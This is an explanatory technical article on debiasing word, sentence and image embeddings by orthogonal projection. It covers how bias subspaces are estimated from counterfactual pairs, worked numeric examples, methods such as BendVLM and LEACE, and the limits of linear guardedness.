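# Removing bias from embeddings by orthogonal projection: how bias subspaces are found, what projecting them out achieves, and where it fails

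## What does it mean to project a bias out of an embedding?

Orthogonal projection is a method for removing an unwanted attribute, such as gender or race, from the numbers an AI model uses to represent a word, sentence or image, without changing the model itself. Users look for the few directions along which the representations vary with the attribute, then delete the part of every representation that lies along them. Researchers have tried this on word embeddings, systems that search and caption images, image generators, and language models that make decisions about people. The calculation is simple, but its effect depends on the geometry of the particular model, which is much harder to determine.

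### Embeddings and similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to represent an input. The first CLIP models, which OpenAI released in 2021 to embed images and text together, used between 512 and 1,024 numbers for each image or caption. A single number usually has no meaning that a person could name. Training puts inputs with similar meanings near one another, so an embedding's meaning comes from its position relative to other embeddings.

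"Near" needs a measure. The dot product of two vectors a and b multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, and the length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, ‖a‖ = √(a·a). Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point opposite ways. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine.

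A direction is a vector of length 1. The dot product of an embedding with a direction is how far the embedding extends in that direction. A subspace is the set of all vectors formed by adding multiples of a few directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane.

CLIP is a working system that uses these ideas. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together on 400 million captioned images from the internet, one to turn images into embeddings and the other to do the same for text. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 image–caption pairs and adjusted both networks to raise the cosine between the embeddings of each image and its own caption, and to lower it for mismatched images and captions. As a result, images and text share one space, in which a photograph of a dog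 lies close to the words "a photo of a dog".

To sort photographs into categories in that space, one embeds a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for each category and assigns each photograph to the sentence with the highest cosine similarity. Radford and colleagues point out that the sentence embeddings then act as the weights of a linear classifier, so editing a sentence embedding also edits the classifier. A search engine can use the same comparison to rank pictures against a typed query. An image generator passes the prompt's embedding to the network that produces the picture. Language models follow a similar pattern. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) describes a model that turns text into a hidden representation and a "head", a further trained component, that turns the representation into a label or a next word.

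In each of these systems, the later stage receives only the embedding. If the embedding of a word unrelated to gender contains some gender information, that information can change the result. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) gives an early example, in which a search for computer science students ranks John's web page above Mary's even though the two pages differ only in the name.

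### The doctor and the female doctor

Suppose someone searches for "a doctor" in a picture library that uses a model like CLIP. This is a neutral input because it doesn't specify gender. But if captions about doctors in the training data were paired with pictures of men more often than women, the embedding of "a doctor" may be closer to pictures of men. A photograph of a female doctor would then rank below an equally good photograph of a male doctor. The library's owner wants to remove this bias.

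If someone types "a female doctor", the input is explicit and the system should return women. A library that returned the same even mixture for both queries would have removed its bias but made its results worse. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BioPro*, build their method around pairs of prompts like these. They object to earlier fairness work that treats all groups identically in every context, because some distinctions between groups are stereotypes and others are what the user specified.

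### Why edit the embedding and leave the model alone

Hardly anyone can remove bias from a model like CLIP by retraining it on better data. Radford and colleagues needed 18 days on 592 graphics processors to train the largest model of one of their designs, and OpenAI has not released the 400 million training pairs. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, takes far less computation. But Lin and colleagues call it often costly and specific to the model at hand, so it must be repeated for each new one. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) argues that one can debias an existing model with relatively little data and no retraining. A projection is also easy to undo, since removing one matrix restores the original system.

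Pérez-Peralta and colleagues sort debiasing methods by whether they change the training data, the learning procedure or the model's outputs. Projection doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories because it changes the embedding after training but before the model produces any output.

Papers in this field often describe their methods as "training-free", meaning that they don't update the model's weights. These methods may still need data, labels and fitting. Lin and colleagues call BioPro entirely training-free, but for captioning they compute its projection from 5,000 synthetic images of men and 5,000 matching images of women, and they fit a threshold on half of a labelled photograph collection to decide which images to project. For image generation, they use prompts about 90 professions, which they list as a "training set" while noting that it serves only to compute the matrix.

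Other methods train a classifier. *IndicFairFace* (2026) studies geographical bias in images of Indian faces. It takes the bias direction from a linear classifier, removes that direction, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until accuracy falls to about 0.5, which is chance level. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) fits a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to the embeddings. Neither method changes the vision-language model, but the quality of the result depends on labelled examples. Applying the projection also requires access to the embeddings, which a service that accepts text and returns text does not normally provide.

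### The projector

Suppose that someone has already found the directions to delete. Together they span the bias subspace, the small set of directions along which the attribute supposedly varies. Write them as the columns of a matrix U, and choose them to be orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two stand at right angles. In symbols, UᵀU = I, where Uᵀ is U with rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The projector is

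P = I − UUᵀ

and the edited embedding is Px. Reading the formula from right to left gives the procedure. Uᵀx takes the dot product of x with each bias direction. Multiplying by U turns those dot products back into a vector, the part of x that lies inside the bias subspace. Subtracting this from x leaves the part perpendicular to the subspace.

Applying the projector a second time changes nothing more:

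P² = (I − UUᵀ)(I − UUᵀ) = I − 2UUᵀ + U(UᵀU)Uᵀ = I − 2UUᵀ + UUᵀ = P

The third step uses UᵀU = I. After one pass there is nothing left inside the subspace to delete.

Bias directions taken directly from data are seldom orthogonal. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) handles this for CLIP by using the embeddings of unwanted attributes as the columns of a matrix A and projecting with P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ. The factor (AᵀA)⁻¹ corrects for the columns' lengths and the overlap between them. If the columns are orthonormal, AᵀA is the identity and the formula reduces to P = I − AAᵀ.

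### A worked example

Take a toy embedding with three numbers, x = (2, 1, 2), and a single bias direction, u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The direction has length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The dot product is

x·u = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2

so x reaches 2 units along the bias direction. Subtracting 2u, which is (1.2, 1.6, 0), gives

Px = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6, 2 − 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 2)

As a check, the dot product of the new vector with u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The length has fallen from √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3 to √(0.64 + 0.36 + 4) = √5, or about 2.24. By the Pythagorean theorem, the original squared length, 9, is the sum of the squared lengths of the removed component, 4, and the new vector, 5.

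Removing the single direction u changed two of the three coordinates, and switched the sign of one, because u has components in both of the first two coordinates. No single coordinate represents gender, so setting one to zero would not have given the same result. In a real embedding, a bias direction will typically have some component in nearly every coordinate, so removing it changes nearly every number slightly. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* gives this as its main objection to methods that edit individual coordinates.

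The shorter length matters for systems that rescale vectors to length 1. They divide the edited vector by √5, which keeps its dot product with u at zero but makes the remaining components larger than they would be if the original x were scaled to length 1. The third coordinate, for example, is about 0.89 after projection and rescaling, compared with about 0.67 in the rescaled original.

An edit can also remove only some of the bias component. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) splits each embedding into the same two parts, one inside the attribute subspace and one perpendicular to it, and proves that the best edited vector, under its criteria for fairness and usefulness, is always some combination of the two. Full orthogonal projection is the extreme case, which keeps none of the part inside the subspace.

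### What this does to the two queries

Return to the picture library. Let q be the embedding of "a doctor", and let m and w be the embeddings of two photographs, one of a man and one of a woman, that are alike in everything else. Two such inputs form a counterfactual pair, and m − w is their difference vector. The man's lead in the ranking is

q·m − q·w = q·(m − w)

If the difference vector lies inside the bias subspace, it is perpendicular to Pq, which has no component there, so the lead becomes exactly zero. The library only needs to edit the query, not the photographs.

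By the same reasoning, if the embedding of "a female doctor" is q plus some vector inside the bias subspace, the projector also sends it to Pq, and the two queries become identical. Projection removes a stereotype and an instruction alike when both lie along the same directions in that subspace, so the user has to decide which inputs to project.

A zero dot product with u shows that gender can no longer be read along u, but the rest of the embedding may still encode it. Embeddings meet a stricter standard, called linear guardedness, when no linear classifier can predict gender from them better than a constant guess.

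### The assumption underneath

The argument about the photographs assumed that the difference vector lies inside the bias subspace. For the method to work in general, this must also hold for doctors and nurses, for close-ups and street scenes, and for pictures the designers never saw. The attribute must therefore vary along the same few directions for all inputs.

This is one version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several claims that share the name. The strong version is that every feature a network uses is a direction, and the weak version is that at least some are. Projection relies on what the survey calls the subspace version, in which all counterfactual pairs of a concept belong to one shared subspace. A familiar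 example is that "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as though a single gender vector separated both pairs.

The evidence that concepts are represented as directions is mixed. Lee and colleagues list language models in which gender, sentiment or political leaning behaves like a direction, and others in which a concept takes a different shape. Some models represent the days of the week as a circle, and some represent numbers as a spiral. Projection can still remove a circle, because a circle lies in a plane and the whole plane can be projected out, but this also removes anything else the model represents in that plane.

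The choice of test also matters. GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, solved 75 percent of the word analogies in one test and fewer than 30 percent in a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that whether a representation is linear can be answered only for a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. They add that a feature can be readable from an embedding even if the model doesn't use it, in which case deleting it would not change the model's behaviour.

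Researchers often assume linearity without checking it. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), for instance, cites the linear representation hypothesis to justify treating a bias that comes from text as a linear subspace "that can be cleanly isolated". Lee and colleagues list more than thirty papers that rely on the hypothesis to justify their methods, and they warn that evidence from one layer or feature does not carry over to another.

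Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) directly tested the "shared by all inputs" part for images in *Do vision models know that three is three?*. They examined 46 image encoders and ten changes, including two to three, clean to dirty and young to old. Each change appeared in several visually unrelated kinds of image. "Three" could be a handwritten digit, three raised fingers or three rendered spheres. Within each kind of image, they paired images from before and after the change by closeness of embedding, averaged the difference vectors into one direction, and measured the cosine between that direction and held-out difference vectors. They then tested the direction on the other kinds of image, and compared every score with scores from random pairs of images.

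Within a single kind of image, 99.1 percent of the tests found a direction that beat the random baseline, but only 52.2 percent did across kinds. Many encoders had learned the same change separately for each kind of image. The success rate across kinds varied with the concept, from 18.3 percent for dry to wet up to 99.3 percent for dog to horse. It was 94.6 percent for young to old, where wrinkles are a cue on both faces and hands. Gender was not among the ten concepts tested. It may well resemble age more than wetness, at least in photographs of people, but that is a guess.

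CLIP-like models did better than encoders trained only to predict labels. For the change from two to three, a CLIP model beat the baseline in all twelve cross-kind comparisons, while a label-trained model beat it in four. This is encouraging for projection, which people mostly apply to CLIP-like models, but the CLIP model's cosines in those comparisons were still small, from 0.08 to 0.29. A difference vector at a cosine of 0.29 to the deleted direction loses only about 8 percent of its squared length (0.29² ≈ 0.08). Some of the shortfall must come from the pairs themselves, since two photographs matched by closeness still differ in many ways besides the concept. Even so, a direction estimated on one kind of picture may remove very little from another, so it seems wise to estimate the subspace on inputs like the ones to be edited.

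### What the method has to achieve

Lin and colleagues set three requirements for a debiasing method, and these make a reasonable standard for projection in general.

Neutral inputs must produce neutral outputs, but what counts as neutral depends on the type of output. When a person's gender is unclear in a photograph, the probability that the caption contains a word such as "man" or "woman" should be close to zero. A generated picture of a person will usually look like a man or a woman, so for image generators Lin and colleagues require that a neutral prompt produce the two about equally often.

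When an input makes gender explicit, such as a photograph that plainly shows a woman or a prompt that specifies one, the edit should leave the probability of the matching output unchanged. Applying the same projection to every input can change that probability, as the two doctor queries showed.

The projection must preserve other meaning, so that a search for a doctor still finds doctors. Lin and colleagues express this requirement as a limit on how far an embedding may move, and they argue that a projection does little harm because it deletes only a few directions out of hundreds or thousands. The projection leaves the perpendicular part of the embedding intact, but even a few deleted directions may hold other information the model stored there. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* acknowledges that where attribute and task are partly entangled, the projection may remove some of what the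 task needs.

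## How is the bias subspace found from counterfactual pairs?

The projector P = I − UUᵀ needs a matrix U whose columns span the bias subspace. Researchers usually estimate U from counterfactual pairs. If two inputs match in everything except gender, whatever separates their embeddings should be gender. No single pair matches that well, so they pool many pairs and keep what the differences have in common:

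1. Collect n pairs, such as "he" and "she".
2. Embed both members of each pair, which gives vectors aᵢ and bᵢ. In a large model, take them from the layer where the edit will happen.
3. Subtract, to get the difference vectors dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ.
4. Stack the difference vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix D.
5. Take the singular value decomposition (SVD), D = UΣVᵀ. It factors D into two sets of orthonormal directions, U and V, and a list of sizes σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the singular values, on the diagonal of Σ.
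6. Keep the first k columns of U as the bias subspace.

The first column, u₁, is the unit vector u that maximizes (u·d₁)² + (u·d₂)² + …, and σ₁² is that maximum. The second column does the same among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. Dividing σ₁² by the sum of the squared singular values gives the share of the differences' total squared length that lies along u₁. Papers usually call this share the variance explained by the first component.

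### Ten pairs of words

Bolukbasi and colleagues established the method using word2vec, which gives each word one fixed embedding, in this case 300 numbers learned from Google News articles. Their ten pairs were she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. They used several pairs because individual words can have uses unrelated to gender. For example, "man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" is a verb when applied to a regulation.

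Each pair was tested on words supplied by crowd workers that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress". Each word was classed as female or male according to which member of the pair lay closer to it. The classification was correct for 75 percent of the words with Mary–John, and for 84 to 93 percent with each of the other nine pairs.

The first principal component of the ten differences, each scaled to length 1, explained most of their variance. Ten random directions in 300 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular, so each component would explain roughly a tenth. The first component's much larger share clearly indicates that the differences have a direction in common.

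The differences between paired words share a direction only in part. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) reports an average cosine of 0.5 between the differences of ten gendered pairs, such as "he" and "she". If all ten differences had unit length and every two had a cosine of exactly 0.5, the first principal component would explain 55 percent of the variance and each of the other nine would explain 5 percent. Projecting out the first component would remove 55 percent of each difference's squared length, so "he" and "she" would still differ even though they helped define the direction.

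### Neutralise and equalise

Bolukbasi and colleagues deal with that remainder in a second step. The first step, neutralise, applies the orthogonal projection only to words that should be neutral, then rescales their vectors to length 1. To identify these words, they took 218 gender-specific words from dictionary definitions, trained a linear classifier on them, and used it to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million entries in the full embedding. They treat every other word as neutral.

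The second step, equalise, works on pairs such as grandmother–grandfather. It replaces the parts of the two embeddings outside the bias subspace with their average, and makes the parts inside it equal in size and opposite in direction. The two words then differ only inside the subspace, so a neutralised word such as "babysit", which has no component there, is equally close to both. Equalising also removes any distinction between the two words that lay outside the subspace, including the regulatory sense of "grandfather".

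Crowd workers judged 19 percent of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped in the original embedding and 6 percent after both steps. The steps also changed the completion of "he is to doctor as she is to …" from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point.

However, debiasing guarantees part of the fall in stereotyped analogies. The analogy test scores two words by the cosine between their difference and she − he. Once she and he are an equalised pair, that cosine is zero for any two neutralised words. The test therefore can't detect gender information that lies elsewhere in the embedding.

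### Which average to subtract

The algorithm that Bolukbasi and colleagues print never subtracts one word of a pair from the other. It subtracts the pair's own average from each word and decomposes the result. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) shows that this amounts to principal component analysis (PCA), the standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most, on a particular input matrix. It also gives the same directions as the six steps above. Let μ = (a + b)/2 be the average of a pair and d = a − b its difference. Then

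a − μ = d/2 and b − μ = −d/2

Bolukbasi and colleagues average the outer products of these two vectors within each pair and add the results over all pairs:

C = Σ ½ [(d/2)(d/2)ᵀ + (−d/2)(−d/2)ᵀ] = ¼ Σ ddᵀ = ¼ DDᵀ

Since D = UΣVᵀ, the product DDᵀ equals UΣ²Uᵀ, so C has the same directions U. Every squared singular value shrinks by a factor of four, so each direction's share of the variance is unchanged. The order within a pair doesn't matter, because d and −d have the same outer product.

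Subtracting the average of the *differences* is another matter, and it is an easy mistake to make. Take three difference vectors in two dimensions, (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0). All three agree on 2 units along the first axis, and the second coordinate is noise. The raw decomposition has

DDᵀ = [12 0; 0 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first direction is (1, 0), with 12/14 or about 86 percent of the variance. Now subtract the average difference, (2, 0), first. The vectors become (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), and the only direction left is (0, 1), which "explains" 100 percent. Projecting it out deletes the noise and leaves the attribute untouched.

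Standard PCA software subtracts the average of the vectors it receives. This has no effect if the input is both halves of every pair, a − μ and b − μ, because their average is already zero. If the input is the differences, the subtraction removes the component they share. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) also distinguishes decomposing the raw data from centring it first. It uses the raw decomposition, whose subspace passes through the origin, and notes that centring allows a subspace that does not.

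To catch the error, we can take the dot product of u₁ with each difference vector, subtracting every pair in the same order. If u₁ is the attribute direction, the signs should nearly all agree. In the example, (1, 0) gives 2, 2 and 2, while (0, 1) gives 1, −1 and 0.

### Sentences, prompts and pictures

Word pairs suit models that give each word one embedding, but newer models embed a word differently in each sentence, so the pairs have to be sentences. In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) made such pairs by swapping a gendered word in a natural sentence for its counterpart, as in "{his/her} fans walked out muttering words like horrible and terrible". The sentences came from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, a television comedy and spoken opinion videos. For religion, they swapped among three terms, such as "Jewish", "Christian" and "Muslim". They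 then removed the leading directions from BERT, a 2018 language model that many researchers use to embed sentences.

Bias was measured by an effect size, which is zero when sentences about, say, careers and families associate equally with men and women. The average absolute effect size was 0.354 in the original BERT. It fell to 0.298 after debiasing with pairs from simple templates such as "This is …", and to 0.256 with pairs from natural sentences. Using more sentences or more sources tended to lower it further and made the results more stable. The method still failed on some tests. On one test of career and family terms, the effect size went from 0.108 to −0.437, which is a larger bias in the opposite direction.

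In the centring formula that Liang and colleagues print, the average of all male sentences is subtracted from each male sentence, and likewise for the female ones. Implementing this as written would remove the average gender difference before the decomposition, leaving mostly variation in what the sentences are about. Their pseudocode has a different subscript, which fits subtracting the average of each pair, so the printed formula may be a mistake.

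The choice of pairs also affects how many directions appear. Two 2019 papers studied ELMo, another early model whose word embeddings depend on the sentence. *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* used differences between gendered words and found one leading direction, less dominant than in word2vec. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* swapped "he" and "she" in 400 sentences but took differences between the embeddings of the *occupation* words in those sentences. It found two leading directions, one apparently for the gender of the context and one for the gender the occupation itself carries. The two results are compatible, since the second paper's pairs measure how gender spreads to neighbouring words.

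A single direction again stands out in recent language models. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) averages each gendered word's embedding over 6,000 contexts before comparing the pairs. In all four models studied, the first component explains far more variance than the rest. For ten random word pairs, tested in one of those models, Llama-3.1-8B, the variance explained declines gradually across components. But averaging removes any variation between contexts, so the result doesn't show that one direction fits every sentence.

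For image generators, the natural pairs are prompts. Lin and colleagues pair "a photo of a male person who works as a doctor" with the same prompt using "female", and do the same for their other occupations. The attribute doesn't have to be a category. For brightness, they pair a prompt for a brightly lit river with one for the same river in the dark.

Matching photographs of real people are much harder to find, so researchers generate images instead. For *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to draw the same scene with people of different race, gender or build. A small change to a prompt normally changes the whole picture, including the background. To limit this, they reused the generator's attention maps, which link regions of the picture to words of the prompt, across all pictures in a set. Too much sharing can prevent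 the person from changing and too little lets the background change, so they varied the amount at random, generated 5.4 million images, and kept about 171,000. In a sample of 100 sets, the final filter raised the share of images that matched their captions from 90.8 to 97.5 percent. Lin and colleagues drew their image pairs for captioning from this dataset.

An image can match its caption without closely matching the other image in its pair. Howard and colleagues require a cosine similarity of only 0.2 between the CLIP embeddings of images in the same set, which is a low threshold for CLIP image embeddings. They also drop sets in which CLIP does not reliably detect the attribute. The remaining pairs therefore show gender in ways CLIP already detects, and a subspace estimated from them may miss subtler cues.

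Some pairs don't mention the group. *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) draws on the social psychology theory that stereotypes vary mainly in warmth and competence. It uses 15 word pairs for each dimension, such as "sociable"/"unsociable" for warmth and "able"/"unable" for competence, and removes those directions to try to reduce gender, race and age bias together. Its test measures how similarly professions rank against the two ends of an attribute, such as young and old. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical.

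With plain orthogonal projection, the warmth and competence pairs raised the age score only from 0.30 to 0.34, while age-specific pairs raised it to 0.60. With a variant that removes a different amount from each word, both kinds of pair scored at least 0.95 on all three attributes. Using warmth and competence pairs saves the work of writing pairs for every group, but it deletes part of the difference between "smart" and "stupid", which many applications need.

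### When the pairs differ in something else

The decomposition returns whatever differences are large and consistent across the pairs, whether or not they reflect gender. Suppose the first coordinate is gender and the second is setting, and that in every pair the picture of the woman is also half a unit more "indoors". Every difference is then (1, 0.5), and the estimated direction is about (0.89, 0.45), however many such pairs are used. Projecting it out leaves 20 percent of the squared length of a pure gender difference, (1, 0), and removes 20 percent of the squared length of a pure setting difference, (0, 1).

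When inconsistent differences are large, the raw decomposition can return the wrong direction. If backgrounds change at random and two pairs give differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3), it returns (0, 1), which is the background direction. The plain average, (1, 0), is correct here because the background changes cancel. The sign check also detects this error, since (0, 1) has dot products of 3 and −3 with the two differences. It can't detect the problem with the indoor pictures, where every difference has the same error, so one has to inspect those pairs directly.

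Using whole embeddings instead of differences has a similar effect. Chuang and colleagues build their projection for CLIP from embeddings of attribute prompts. If a and b are the embeddings of "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", the subspace they span contains a − b but also a + b. The sum captures what the prompts share, including that each describes a photo of a person.

### How many directions, and how many pairs?

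With n pairs there are at most n directions to choose from. The case for keeping only one is strongest for word embeddings. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* reports that there is roughly one important gender direction and that the others look much like random ones. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026), which covers three kinds of word embedding, finds the variance spread over more directions. The first component explains about 48 percent of it, the first five nearly 80 percent, and the first ten over 93 percent. Removing the first component eliminates most of the bias measured along the gender direction, but that measure favours the first component by design.

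The directions in the tail may capture some gender, but they also capture differences specific to each pair, and deleting those differences removes ordinary meaning. *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* (2020), which estimates a separate subspace for each layer of the model, warns that omitting many directions can add noise and lower the quality of the embeddings.

Attributes with more than two values may need more than one direction. Three embeddings centred on their average lie in a plane, so a triple such as synagogue–church–mosque spans up to two directions, and keeping only one direction (k = 1) would usually miss the other.

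No formula gives the right k. A reasonable procedure is to run the same decomposition on random pairs and keep only the components that clearly exceed the random ones. This can still mislead, because *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* found a marked drop in the singular values even when only one word of each pair was gendered. It helps to check what the direction represents, as *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) does by ranking a whole vocabulary by cosine with the first component. Gendered words appeared at the extremes for gender pairs, even shuffled ones, but not for random pairs.

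A small number of pairs can be enough to estimate the bias direction closely if their errors are independent. Suppose each unit-length difference is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that pair, equal in length, and that the specific parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to one another. Any two differences then have a cosine of 0.5, which matches the average reported above. The average of n such differences has a cosine of √(n/(n + 1)) with the shared direction, which is 0.71 for one pair, 0.95 for ten and 0.995 for a hundred.

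Relying on one pair is therefore risky. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* found that common bias measures change with the pair chosen and can assign opposite biases to a word and its plural. Beyond a few dozen pairs, variety probably helps more than quantity. Errors in different pairs are seldom independent, which may be why Liang and colleagues got better results when they added new sources of sentences but kept the total at 1,080.

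### When projection equals training on a fair corpus

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proves that, under strict conditions, projection can do exactly what its users want for word embeddings. The proof starts from the fact that word2vec (in its usual version) and GloVe implicitly factorise a large table M, whose entry M(w, x) records how strongly the words w and x occur together in the training text. Training gives each word an embedding and a second, "context" vector, chosen so that the dot product w·x_c of w's embedding and x's context vector is close to M(w, x).

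A word w is unbiased with respect to a set S of word pairs if M(w, x) = M(w, y) for every pair (x, y) in S. "Door", for example, is unbiased with respect to male–female if it is equally associated with both words. By the theorem, projecting out the span of *all* the difference vectors x − y makes the table rebuilt from the edited embeddings unbiased with respect to S. The edited embeddings are then equivalent to ones trained without error on an unbiased corpus.

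The proof is short. If the factorisation is exact, and the context vectors keep the geometry of the word vectors without reflecting it, each context vector is the word's embedding times one constant λ. For an edited word w,

M(w, x) − M(w, y) = w·(x_c − y_c) = λ w·(x − y) = 0

because the projection has made w perpendicular to x − y.

Common practice breaks several of the conditions. Real factorisations have errors. The embeddings must keep their original lengths and the subspace must be the full span of the differences, but Bolukbasi and colleagues scale their embeddings to length 1 and keep only the top direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues also stress that the guarantee holds only for the listed pairs. A word that is unbiased with respect to man–woman may still be biased with respect to policeman–policewoman if the two differences are not parallel.

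The full-span condition makes the theorem hard to use with many pairs. In a CLIP model with 512-dimensional embeddings, 512 slightly noisy pairs would almost certainly span the entire space, and the projection would delete everything. The proof also covers only embeddings that factorise such a table, so it gives no guarantee for CLIP or large language models.

### One subspace for every input?

All the methods described so far estimate one subspace and apply it to every input they edit. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that a single bias subspace exists across all possible sentences. In image experiments by Sonthalia and colleagues, however, directions learned on one kind of picture often failed on another, which gives reason to doubt this.

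In *BendVLM*, Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the hypothesis that one bias subspace works for every input to CLIP-like models. They argue that the direction from "a picture of a male nurse" to "a picture of a female nurse" may differ from the direction between a baby boy and a baby girl. BendVLM therefore builds a new subspace for each query. For the query "a picture of a nurse", a small language model writes male and female versions, and the method subtracts the original query's embedding from the embedding of each. To reduce noise, the set of vectors that define the subspace also includes the embeddings of generic prompts such as "a picture of a man". The method then projects the query's embedding away from all of these vectors.

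The search can still be unfair after this step, because the directions come from text while the ranking compares the query with images. Photographs of male and female nurses may differ along directions that the text pairs don't capture, and the query can keep a component along those directions. WRING, another method for vision-language models, works better with directions from images than with directions from text. BendVLM adds a second step that uses photographs with gender labels. It picks the 100 photographs of men and the 100 of women most similar to the query, averages each group to get μ₁ and μ₂, and moves the query the smallest distance that makes it equally similar to both averages.

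Gerych and colleagues give the solution for two groups as a fairly long formula. Writing δ = μ₁ − μ₂, it simplifies to

z* = z − (z·δ / δ·δ) δ, rescaled to length 1

where z is the query after the first step. This is another orthogonal projection, with δ as the bias direction. BendVLM thus contains both ways of finding a direction, one from counterfactual pairs of text and one from the averages of labelled groups, and its authors tested each step alone.

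They searched a collection of celebrity photographs for people with a given hair colour. In the table, gender imbalance is the divergence between the gender mix of the results and that of the collection, where 0 means a perfect match. Accuracy measures how well the search ranks photographs by hair colour for the gender on which it does worse, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The single projection is the one from Chuang and colleagues.

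| Edit to the query | Imbalance, smaller CLIP | Accuracy, smaller CLIP | Imbalance, larger CLIP | Accuracy, larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.701 | 0.118 | 0.761 |
| One projection for all queries | 0.071 | 0.775 | 0.146 | 0.807 |
| Text pairs for each query | 0.094 | 0.772 | 0.102 | 0.796 |
| Labelled group averages for each query | 0.036 | 0.700 | 0.021 | 0.754 |
| Both BendVLM steps | 0.016 | 0.772 | 0.011 | 0.802 |

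Compared with the single projection, estimating text directions separately for each query left more imbalance in the smaller model and less in the larger one. Most of the gain in fairness came from the labelled photographs, while the gain in accuracy came from the text directions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against a shared subspace, and stronger evidence that directions for an image search should come from images.

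With true counterfactual pairs, the difference between the two group averages equals the average of the pair differences, but with ordinary labelled photographs it can also include other differences between the groups. If 80 percent of the men in a collection are doctors and 20 percent are nurses, and the women are the reverse, the difference between the averages is the gender direction plus 0.6 times the difference between doctor and nurse. Projecting it out would damage a search for either profession. BendVLM reduces this problem by averaging only photographs that resemble the query, so for a query about nurses it compares male nurses with female nurses.

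The method still needs labelled photographs like the ones people will search. When Gerych and colleagues used labelled photographs from a different collection, the remaining imbalance roughly tripled, to 0.046 in the smaller model and 0.036 in the larger one. Both figures were still lower than with the single projection.

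## How much of the attribute survives the projection?

BendVLM's results measure how fair one kind of search becomes. A harder test is whether someone with the edited embeddings could still infer the attribute. Researchers usually check this by training a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict an attribute such as gender from the embeddings. Linear guardedness, the standard introduced earlier, means that no linear probe beats a constant guess.

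### Equal averages

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from embeddings, proves that embeddings linearly guard an attribute exactly when all groups have the same average embedding. Embeddings linearly guard an attribute if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant predictor. A linear predictor gives each embedding x a score w·x + b, and a constant predictor has w = 0, so it gives every embedding the same score. A loss function turns scores into penalties, and it is convex if its graph never curves downward, as with the logistic loss used for many linear probes.

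One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that under a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. If both groups have the same average embedding μ, both have average score w·μ + b, so the predictor can't have a lower average loss than a constant score of w·μ + b.

For the other half, suppose that the averages μ₁ and μ₀ differ, and let p be the share of inputs in group 1. Under the logistic loss, the best constant predictor gives every input a probability p of belonging to group 1. As w moves away from zero, the gradient of the average loss is

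−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

This isn't zero, so a small step in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss. A linear predictor can therefore use any difference between the averages.

The theorem is about loss, and accuracy can behave differently. For example, if nine men are at 1 on a line and one is at −9, while nine women are at −1 and one is at 9, both groups average zero, so logistic regression returns a constant. But a threshold at zero classifies 90 percent of them correctly. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* warns about such outliers and offers a variant that uses a kind of median, though this takes a lot of computation in hundreds of dimensions.

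### What pairs leave behind

Projection turns the group averages into Pμ₁ and Pμ₀, which are equal only if P(μ₁ − μ₀) = 0, meaning that the mean difference μ₁ − μ₀ lies entirely inside the removed subspace. Removing directions found from counterfactual pairs therefore guarantees linear guardedness only if the span of those directions contains the mean difference for the whole population of inputs. There is little reason to expect this when the directions come from ten word pairs.

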